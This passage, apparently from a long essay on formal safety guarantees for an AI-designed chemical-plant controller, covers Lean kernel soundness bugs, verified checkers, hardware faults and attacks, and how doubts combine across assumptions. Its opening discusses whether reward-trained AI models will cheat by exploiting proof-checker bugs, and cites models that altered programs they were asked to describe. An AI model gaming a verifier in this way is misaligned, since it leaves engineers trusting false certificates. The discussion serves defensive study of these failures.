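All five Lean flaws required deliberately constructed input, so their importance for the plant depends on who wrote the certificate. An engineer trying to write a correct certificate would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, also distinguishes honest from malicious proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It describes the blue check marks as sufficient for everyday honest work but recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

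Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, and he dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a bet on whether agents will start doing so unasked. One of the bettors, Max, expects models to exploit such bugs because companies train them by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and this kind of training "consistently produces models that cheat". He also wonders whether OpenAI found some of the bugs it reported by accident. According to the release notes, the three it reported for the September release came from deliberate adversarial testing.

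Max's worry is reasonable. Misu and colleagues found hundreds of cases in which a model asked to describe a program had changed the program instead. Getting a kernel to accept an invalid proof is much harder, but models have done it when asked.

De Moura rejects a proposal, made after the Collatz case, to restrict metaprogramming, the feature that lets a Lean file run its own code and pass unusual definitions to the kernel. A cheater can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. For the same reason, he wants the kernel to run in its own process.

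### Checkers that come with a proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean had gained a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command runs both the official kernel and a version of it that stops when it detects corrupted memory, plus four other kernels. Of these four, nanoda and lean4lean already existed, while con-leche and con-ron are new.

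Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean, together with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Breitner. The proof gives every term and every type a meaning in set theory. If e is a term, t is a type and square brackets stand for the corresponding sets, then:

$$\text{con-leche accepts } e : t \;\Rightarrow\; [e] \in [t], \qquad [\text{False}] = \varnothing$$

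If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the set for that proof would be a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept such a proof unless set theory is inconsistent. This shows both that the program follows the rules and that the rules themselves are safe, which are the two steps from an accepted proof to a true statement.

Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. That would have shown only that the particular proof being checked was valid, and the extra work made the checker too slow for practical use. Con-leche's proof covers every run in advance, so the program doesn't have to justify its steps. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

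Con-leche still rests on several assumptions. Its proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as Gödel's theorem would suggest. The proof also has to be valid. An AI wrote it and the official kernel checked it, but people had found several bugs in that kernel in the preceding months, so it would be wise to have nanoda check the proof as well. Checking the proof with Con-leche itself would add little assurance, because an unsound checker might accept an invalid proof of its own soundness. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement of consistency means what it should. This is the specification problem again, but for a statement that thousands of users share.

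The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share the same bug, so running both checkers guards against a bug in either one. It doesn't guard against a mistake in con-leche's consistency proof, since con-ron depends on the same proof. Con-ron also depends on Aeneas.

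On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks as they finished. The checker nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, though five of them needed more than its default time limit.

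That was a newer version of con-leche. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had declined the proof because they didn't support one of the types it used. Declining a valid proof is inconvenient but isn't a failure of soundness. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and listed con-leche and con-ron among the checkers run on it.

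Sutherland had compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits used to display false check marks. The later checks avoided this kind of problem because they read an exported file with no executable code.

The plant's engineers could treat their certificate in the same way. If an AI wrote it and current versions of the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accept it, a doubt of 0.001 seems defensible again. They should keep the exported file so that, whenever somebody finds a new bug, they can run the corrected checkers on the old certificate and learn within minutes whether it still passes. No comparable test exists for the specification or the world model.

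Very long proofs will make this harder. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and the current way of running external kernels can't handle proofs of that size.

### Verifiers that estimate probabilities

The plant's certificate states a probability. Some verifiers derive a bound on it from the model's equations, and a kernel can check that derivation like any other proof. Others simulate the model many times and count the failures, which requires additional statistical assumptions.

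Three million simulated days without a failure are good evidence that the risk per day is at most one in a million, by the same arithmetic as for the 35 days of watching the real vessel. But a controller with a slightly higher risk would still pass this test almost 5% of the time. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the engineers would need 6.9 million days without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the simulator's random numbers behave as independent draws and that the engineers run the test only once. If they repeat a failed test with new random numbers, up to ten attempts in all, a slightly substandard controller can pass about 40% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend world models that allow for a range of possible odds, but each simulation run has to use particular odds, so three million runs with one set of odds don't establish a bound for the others.

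Using an AI to search for controllers makes the problem worse here too. If an AI designs 1,000 controllers that are all slightly too dangerous, and engineers test each one on three million simulated days, about 50 will pass.

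## Whether the hardware runs what was verified

The certificate for the chemical plant is about a program, but a physical computer opens the valve. Hardware integrity means that this computer does only what the proof allows the program to do, or, with B again standing for a set of possible behaviours:

$$B_{\text{machine}} \subseteq B_{\text{program}}$$

Several kinds of trouble can break this link or get around it:

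- *Random faults.* A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, or one chip has a tiny defect and sometimes adds wrongly.
- *Design flaws.* Every chip of a given model has the same mistake.
- *Tampering.* Somebody opens the machine, or runs software on it that disturbs its memory.
- *Leaks through timing.* The machine computes the right results, but the time it takes gives away something secret.

Information leaks are unusual because the formula can hold while they happen. If B describes only what the program computes, a machine that leaks a password through its timing stays within B. The leak threatens the 10-bar limit only if an intruder can use the password to replace the controller.

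Timing can also matter directly. The proof that the pressure peaks at 9.3 bar assumed that the controller reacts to each reading immediately. If another program on the same computer delayed the controller by more than 3.5 seconds, the pressure could pass 10 bar even if every instruction ran correctly.

The proof checker, the controller and any program that monitors the controller all run on hardware. If they share a machine, a single fault could make the checker accept a bad proof, corrupt the controller and disable the monitor. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the links were independent would then give the wrong answer.

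Running programs on separate chips in one machine may not isolate them enough. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes work from 2026 in which researchers caused errors in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and used them to take over all of the main processor's memory. The attack needed a protective feature to be off, as it is by default, but another team soon took control of a machine with the feature on. AI models usually run on GPUs, so the same attack could compromise a monitor on the main processor of the same machine.

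The engineers can easily guard against a faulty computer running the checker by rechecking the certificate on several others before the plant starts. But the controller has to work every second on whatever computer is connected to the valve.

### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. Their paper on the proof, *seL4*, names four things that they assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code.

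They later removed the compiler from this list. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the binary, the machine code the processor runs, implements the C code. An automatic tool compares the compiler's output with the C code, and the comparison should fail if the compiler has mistranslated seL4. This moves some of the doubt to the verifier, because the comparison uses two automatic solvers that the developers consider less well assured than their main proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The change still seems worthwhile, since a wrong binary now gets through only if the compiler and the comparison both go wrong.

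In early 2025, according to seL4's FAQ, the proofs extended to the binary on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but only to the C code on 64-bit x86, the type in most servers.

The developers publish what remains in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
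| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and set up its first state |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and address translation correctly, without side effects on its own behaviour |
| Virtual memory | People listed every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved |
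| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Information channels | The model includes every route by which information can flow |

Only the proof of confidentiality, which shows that programs can't read one another's secrets, needs the last assumption, and the developers know that assumption is false. They also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. Both of these assumptions concern the verifier's soundness. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the assumptions in the table.

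Whoever builds the system has to make some of these assumptions true. If the plant's control computer has a network card that writes directly to memory, a faulty driver could let the card overwrite the kernel. The engineers would have to verify that driver too, or leave out the card.

The project's record supports the advice. The seL4 developers report that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

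### A proof that left out time

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. When one program uses some of its own memory, it may push another program's data out of the cache. The second program then takes longer to read that data, and it can work out from the delay which part of memory the first one used. Two programs can pass information this way even if the operating system forbids them to communicate.

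Spectre, which became public in January 2018, combines this trick with speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. Nearly all fast processors do this. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the cache still shows which data it loaded. An attacker can provoke wrong guesses that make the loaded data depend on a secret, then work out the secret from the delays.

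The kernel's developers had already proved confidentiality for 8,830 lines of C code. Their paper on that proof, also called *seL4*, excludes fine-grained hardware timing. Spectre therefore did not invalidate the theorem, but secrets could still leak. Anyone who had read "proved confidential" without the assumptions would have misjudged the risk from the start, because researchers had known about cache timing for years.

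Meltdown, announced together with Spectre, was a plainer design flaw that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many processors. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, wrote on the seL4 mailing list (2020) that his team had added a defence as soon as the flaw became public. If manufacturers sell broken hardware, he wrote, kernel developers can only add workarounds afterwards, and verification has to assume that the hardware behaves sanely. In a talk later that year, *seL4 State of the Union* (2020), he also said that seL4's verification didn't cover timeliness, which is the plant's problem when its controller reacts late.

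His group wants to replace the workarounds with *time protection*. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it would clear every cache and buffer on the processor core, then wait until a fixed time before starting the second program. It would divide the larger caches between programs instead of clearing them. *Time Protection*, a project page from his group, Trustworthy Systems, reports that complete protection is impossible on present hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no instruction for clearing many of the buffers, and that some of the processors gave no way to switch off the corresponding feature.

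So the researchers wrote down what a processor would have to provide, which they call a new hardware–software contract. Collaborators at ETH Zurich have built an experimental RISC-V processor with the missing features, including a single instruction that clears all state on the core and waits for a set time. The company PlanV is to formally verify that instruction's implementation.

The kernel proof has been slow. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, September 2026) describes the first plan, which was to have the kernel's abstract model track every memory address the kernel touches. This changed the model in more than 125 places where existing proofs relied on nothing changing, and more than 685 breakages remained after some repairs. When the team finishes, confidentiality will rest on the assumption that the chip meets the contract. That assumption is better than the present one,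 which is known to be false, and a chip designer can check it without knowing anything about seL4.

### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) described the problem at Facebook, which had tested hundreds of thousands of machines for it. They warned that tracing such an error to its source can take months.

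Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. Engineers had reduced the rate for the older kind of random bit flip to one per million. Meta (2022) found that brief tests run alongside normal work could detect 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days, but only longer tests on machines taken out of service could detect the other 30%.

Defective chips produce wrong outputs fairly often. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that processors already known to be defective produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. For defective AI accelerators running real training jobs, the median was 916,000.

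Suppose these figures applied to the plant's control computer. There would be one chance in a thousand that its chip is defective, and a defective chip would have about a 2% chance of producing a wrong output during a 24-hour run. That makes about 20 in a million for each run, compared with the certificate's limit of one in a million for passing 10 bar. (Most wrong outputs would do no harm, because the valve opens slightly early or a log entry is off.)

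The risk over a year can't be much above one in a thousand, the chance of owning a faulty chip, because the same few chips make all the errors. Multiplying the daily risk by 365 would give about 0.7%, which is too high. The engineers should therefore focus on testing the chip before and during use. A year of correct running is good evidence about this computer, though it doesn't rule out a defect that develops with age.

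In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied AI model training on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each machine with a healthy one and made the software fully deterministic, so any difference within a pair had to come from the hardware. Three of the 15 showed no errors in the first experiment, while on the worst one almost 3% of the values in one type of computation were wrong on average. The errors came in bursts.

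The errors had a small effect on any single training step, at most about 5% of the size of the correct update. But over many steps the models drifted to different weights than they would have reached without the errors, and some fine-tuning runs ended with a ruined model. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the largest initial disturbances to training often fade, while some smaller ones do permanent damage.

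If engineers train a controller on a faulty chip and then verify the resulting weights, the proof still holds for those weights. The guarantee can fail if errors occur after verification, either in the stored weights or in the computer that runs them.

Simple checks catch few of these errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU for over three million simulator hours. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinities or "not a number" values, which a program could easily spot. The rest looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so an engineer who tests a controller by flipping single bits will not reproduce most of them.

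### Faults that somebody causes

Memory cells sit so close together that repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary processors for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do it on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, where they produced eight bit flips with error correction off.

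In each of five image-recognition models, flipping a single bit cut accuracy by between 56% and 80%. A model's weights are stored with an exponent, much like scientific notation. In the 16-bit format attacked, flipping the exponent's top bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, and one weight that large can swamp everything else the network computes.

NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in each small block of memory and detects two. This stopped the attacks known at the time. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with error correction off. In the parts of memory they tested, 387 blocks had two flipped bits and two blocks had three, which error correction can fail to detect.

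With error correction on, they could crash an A6000 about once an hour, and they also gained full administrative control of a machine. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides computing for researchers, passed NVIDIA's new guidance on to its members in August.

Lin and colleagues didn't measure model accuracy in the same way. All four GPUs use a type of memory found in workstations and smaller servers, while the largest AI systems mostly use another type. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU, so the plant's engineers could block this route by giving the controller its own machine. A developer who rents part of a GPU in the cloud doesn't have that option.

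Cloud customers rely instead on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that encrypt a program's memory and can send a signed statement of which program is running. For a remote customer, this statement is the closest thing to direct evidence that the machine runs what was verified.

In late 2025 researchers broke these protections with physical attacks. Two of them, Battering RAM and Wiretap, became public on 30 September and worked against Intel and AMD processors with an older kind of memory. According to CybersecAsia, both exploited a design flaw: the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can learn to recognize it. TEE.fail followed a month later. It works with newer memory and defeats the latest protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attack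 takes three minutes once the attacker has physical access and control of the operating system's kernel.

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms the finding but keeps such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. Schneier replies that an enclave is supposed to protect against them. He is right about what customers expect, but Intel's exclusion is useful to anyone writing a conditional guarantee because it states the assumption that nobody untrustworthy handles the machine. The plant's engineers can enforce that assumption with a lock and a guard, while a cloud customer on another continent has to trust the provider to enforce it.

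### Bugs in the software underneath

The platform also includes compilers and runtimes, and random testing has shown where these fail. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues, whose results seL4's developers quote, spent about six CPU-years compiling random programs with it. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where code is rearranged to run faster, but they found none in CompCert's. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in the part that first reads the program, its front end, which had no proof at the time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested that they couldn't get to produce wrong code.

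A test of lean-zip in April 2026 came out much the same. AI agents had written this compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented it as correct "for every possible input". (The theorem alone would also hold for a program that never compresses anything.)

The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and told it to look for faults. It ran the library about 105.8 million times on distorted inputs over some 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

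- The part that reads archive files trusted a size written in the file, and a false size could crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime could reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean up to then.

The runtime bug is the more serious of the two for a guarantee, because every compiled Lean program, including some of the proof checkers, uses the runtime. The runtime is written in C++, so no Lean proof covers it.

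### Proving the lower layers too

Engineers can also remove an assumption about the platform by proving it. They prove the program safe, then prove that the compiler preserves its behaviour and that the processor's circuits carry out the compiled instructions correctly:

$$B_{\text{circuit}} \subseteq B_{\text{instructions}} \subseteq B_{\text{source}} \subseteq B_{\text{safe}}$$

The conclusion is that every behaviour of the circuit is safe, and the layers in between no longer appear in it. If the engineers misdescribe an instruction, but the compiler proof and the processor proof both succeed using the same wrong description, the circuit is still safe. With seL4, the same mistake could make the guarantee false, because the processor comes from a manufacturer and has no such proof.

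In 2019 the developers of CakeML, a verified compiler, connected it to Silver, a simple processor they had also verified. This let them prove what the circuits would do when running a given program, and they ran the result on a reconfigurable chip. Their theorem still assumes that commercial tools turn the circuit description into the right configuration, that the chip works, and that the memory and other devices around the processor behave as modelled.

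Two years later, researchers at MIT proved a small but complete system correct, a lamp that people switch on and off over a network. They wrote its software in their language Bedrock2 and verified the program, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor together. A single theorem relates the messages that reach the processor to the signals it sends to the lamp. The theorem does not cover the network chip, the lamp or the tools that configure the processor's chip.

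Both systems are tiny compared with a server or a cluster of GPUs. Proofs are also hard to join when the layers come from different projects. A verified controller on seL4 would need proved facts about each request it makes to the kernel. Sison points out that nobody has proved that the kernel's specification matches its manual's description of these requests. For requests that wait for another program to act, no published kernel verification had attempted such a proof. His group has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases.

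In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed going much further with *provably compliant hardware*, which would check a formal proof that an action meets the rules before carrying it out. Such a GPU might run only AI programs that come with a proof of safety. The hardware would also detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys, making the chip useless to a thief.

This would make it much harder to run an unverified program, but the guarantee would still require correct rules, a chip manufactured as designed, and a model of every physical way to read or alter the chip. The makers of trusted execution environments also had a model of attackers, but it excluded a device on the memory connection. An engineer can prove that a sensor's signal erases the keys, but whether the sensor detects every kind of intrusion has to be tested physically, with tools such as drills and lasers, and those tests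 cover only the methods the testers think to try.

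## When the links do not form a simple chain

People often take the weakest-link saying to mean that a system is only as safe as its least assured assumption. At the chemical plant this is the specification, with a doubt of 0.10, so the engineers should apparently worry about it most. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- *The guarantee needs every link.* If any one of the four assumptions is false, the guarantee doesn't apply.
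- *A failed link leaves no safety.* Once an assumption is false, people should expect harm.
- *Links fail separately.* Whatever makes one assumption false doesn't affect the others.
- *Nothing outside the chain catches a failure.* No alarm, second valve or operator prevents the harm.

The plant's guarantee does need every link, because its formula joins the four assumptions with "and". Engineers who build systems out of parts rely on the same logic. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) give each part a contract that lists what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. If a part fails to provide its guarantee, any system that relies on it loses its own guarantee. For example, if a pump delivers less cooling water than its contract specifies, the cooling system can no longer guarantee the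 vessel's temperature, although the vessel may still stay cool.

### What a failed link costs

To allow for this, write dᵢ for the doubt about link i, and hᵢ for the chance of harm in a 24-hour run if that assumption is false. Harm can happen while all four assumptions are true, and the guarantee limits the chance of this to ε. Otherwise it happens while at least one is false. The chance that assumption i is false and harm occurs is dᵢhᵢ. As with the sum of doubts, adding these up for the four links can only overstate the total. Therefore:

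$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_i d_i h_i$$

This holds even if the links are dependent. Setting every hᵢ to 1 gives the plant's worst-case bound of 0.161. Ord and colleagues used the same chance of catastrophe for every flaw in an argument, whereas here each link has its own.

The chances of harm in this table are invented, and much more pessimistic than the record of similar vessels:

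| Link | Doubt | Chance of harm in a day if false | Contribution over a day | Contribution over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| World model | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Verifier | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hardware | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Sum | | | 0.0071 | 0.158 |

A bad specification hurts someone only if the controller vents gas while people are in the car park, and a sticking valve matters only when it has to open. An invalid certificate is more worrying because the controller may be unsafe, in which case no valid certificate exists. Compromised hardware is given the highest probability of harm because someone who has broken into the control computer probably wants to do damage.

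Over one day, the hardware contributes 0.005 to the bound and the specification contributes 0.001, although the specification is the least assured link. Halving the doubt about the hardware lowers the bound by 0.0025, five times as much as halving the doubt about the specification.

The engineers can also split a link without changing the total risk. Suppose half the doubt about the hardware is about tampering, which has a 0.98 chance of causing harm, and the other half is about random faults, which have a 0.02 chance. Tampering then contributes 0.0049 to the risk and random faults contribute 0.0001, which still add up to 0.005. Preventing tampering, for example with a better lock on the control room, would therefore reduce the risk far more than installing a better chip.

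The order changes over a longer period. The last column assumes that a false assumption stays false, that each day brings a new chance of harm, and that nobody notices the problem. After a year, the chance of harm from almost any false assumption is close to 1, so the order again depends mostly on how doubtful each assumption is. The specification ranks above the hardware after 11 days. For a plant that runs for years without anybody checking its assumptions, the least assured link is the main worry.

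### Assumptions with room to spare

The chance of harm also depends on how the engineers state an assumption. Their proof assumes that the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second. At a rate of 0.21, the assumption is false, but the pressure still peaks below 9.4 bar. If the other limits hold, the pressure can pass 10 bar only when the rate is above 0.34.

Suppose there is a 3% chance that the rate exceeds 0.2 and, if it does, a 2% chance of harm. This contributes 0.0006 to the probability of harm. The engineers could restate the assumption as "at most 0.34", which the proof also supports. If they estimate a 0.1% chance that the rate exceeds 0.34, the chance of harm when it does must be 60%, because the contribution is still 0.0006. The assumption now looks thirty times less likely to fail, but the plant is no safer.

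In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) wanted to predict accidents by checking, while a system runs, whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold. They looked for assumptions whose failure usually makes the system unsafe, because if the system usually stayed safe after an assumption failed, most of the alarms would be false.

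They call an assumption *safety-relevant* up to a bound e₂ if runs of the model that violate it stay safe with probability at most e₂. The model itself is safety-relevant up to e₁ if real runs that it leaves out stay safe with probability at most e₁. They then prove:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{assumptions violated}) \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

This is an upper limit on safety, so the chance of harm after a failure is at least 1 − e₁ − e₂. In simulations by Ruchkin and colleagues, only 18% of a car's runs and 6% of an underwater vehicle's runs stayed safe when the assumptions failed.

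For these systems, the premise that a failed link leaves no safety is nearly true. One reason is probably that the researchers chose the assumptions by dividing the possible conditions into small boxes, running the verifier on each, and keeping every box that passed. This left few safe conditions outside the assumptions. Restating the plant's limit as 0.34 would have the same effect.

### Giving a link a substitute

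Engineers can arrange things so that the guarantee no longer needs every link. The plant's engineers might build one world model from the chemistry of the reaction and another from years of pressure records. If they prove the controller safe in both, only one of the models has to be faithful:

$$S \wedge (W_1 \vee W_2) \wedge V \wedge H \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon$$

The two models are in parallel, while the other links remain in series. Specifications can also be put in parallel, since a controller that meets two of them is safe if either one is adequate. However, requiring the controller to satisfy both makes a proof harder to find and may reduce production.

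If two models each have a 0.05 chance of being wrong and fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.0025. Even if their errors overlap completely, the pair is as reliable as the better model. Parallel supports are like Varian's example of a city with several walls, where the highest wall determines how well the city is protected.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general rules, because engineers often add a claim to reinforce another. In their example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%, and an automatic analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.5%.

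They then suppose that the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying this by 99.5% gives an overall confidence of 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low, because the engineers still have the test results even if the methods overlap completely. Using 95% for that case gives about 99% overall.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much a second line of argument adds when it shares weaknesses with the first, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim in their example is that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure. It depends on the oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. The other leg is a proof that the program meets its specification, and it depends on the specification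 being correct.

In one case, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, which is a large improvement but less than the 0.014 that multiplying the doubts would have given. The case is favourable because its figures make a wrong oracle less likely when the specification is wrong. (The paper gives the covariance between these two errors as positive, but its table of probabilities makes it negative.) In practice, people often derive the oracle from the specification, so an error in one is likely to carry over to the other. In another case, where the two errors are positively correlated and the other figures differ somewhat, the proof leaves a doubt of 0.12, the tests leave 0.074, and both together leave 0.062, so adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

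Passing tests can even lower confidence in a system. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases and found one in which 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable or that the oracle misses failures, just as a pressure gauge that has read 6 bar for a month may be stuck. In this case, doubt about the oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright don't say whether real experts would ever hold beliefs like these.

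### Monitors and backups

The bound so far assumes that nothing intervenes after a link fails. Let mᵢ be the chance that a backup fails to prevent the harm that link i would otherwise cause. The bound becomes:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_i d_i h_i m_i$$

Suppose the engineers fit a mechanical relief valve that opens at 9.5 bar and fails once in 100 demands. The hardware contribution for one day drops from 0.005 to 0.00005, and the world model and verifier contributions also drop by a factor of 100. The specification still contributes 0.001, because neither the specification nor the valve protects against toxic gas, and the valve may vent more of it over the car park. The total falls from 0.0071 to about 0.0011, and the specification now accounts for 94% of it.

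A backup can also be a second controller. In a simplex architecture, a complicated AI controller normally runs the system while a simple controller stands by. Before each step, a small program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety after that step. If not, the simple controller takes over at once. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the check, each over the conditions in which it will be used, however complicated the AI controller is.

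Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, study pairs like this, in which channel A is complex and channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state the resulting bound:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ is not perfect})$$

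The pair can fail only if the backup, B, is imperfect, and the bound then assumes the worst case, that B fails whenever the AI controller, A, does. The engineers therefore don't need to know how often the two fail on the same demand. If A mishandles one pressure surge in 1,000 and there is a 2% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that the pair fails on a given surge is at most 1 in 50,000. The engineers still have to estimate both figures, and one misunderstanding about the vessel could make both estimates too low.

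A backup that isn't always on needs something to trigger it. Ruchkin and colleagues use monitors that estimate, from the sensor readings so far, the probability that each assumption holds. In their two examples, neural networks steer a car that has to climb a hill within 110 steps and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One monitor estimates whether the system's state lies in the region that the proof covers. The other checks whether the latest readings fit the model, which they may not if the hill is steeper than assumed or one of the underwater vehicle's fins is stuck.

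They then compared ways of combining the two estimates into one prediction of safety. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system stayed safe. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a safe moment than to an unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction from | Car: error | Car: ranking | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: ranking |
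|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

The product did better than either monitor alone and better than the average. The average overstates confidence here, as it did for the plant's four figures. The last two methods did better than the product on some measures, but they need data on both monitors and the assumptions together, whereas the product lets different teams build the monitors separately. Ruchkin and colleagues didn't test the minimum, which would be the literal weakest-link rule.

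Even the product was overconfident by about 0.18 in its worst range. Retuning it to be more cautious fixed this for the vehicle but not for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety.

### When one cause defeats several links

A common cause has opposite effects on links in series and links in parallel. For links in series it helps. The literal rule, that a guarantee is exactly as strong as its weakest link, is right if the stronger assumptions are false only when the weakest is, so it needs links that *don't* fail separately. (Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. For assumptions that are all needed, a shared cause normally makes the product more conservative.)

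Substitutes and backups help less when they share a cause of failure. If two models each work with probability 0.95, the probability that at least one works is 0.9975 if they fail independently, but only 0.95 if they always fail together.

Knight and Leveson's classic 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already relying on redundant programs. The Airbus A310, for example, had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. This works unless both programs make the same mistake.

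Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

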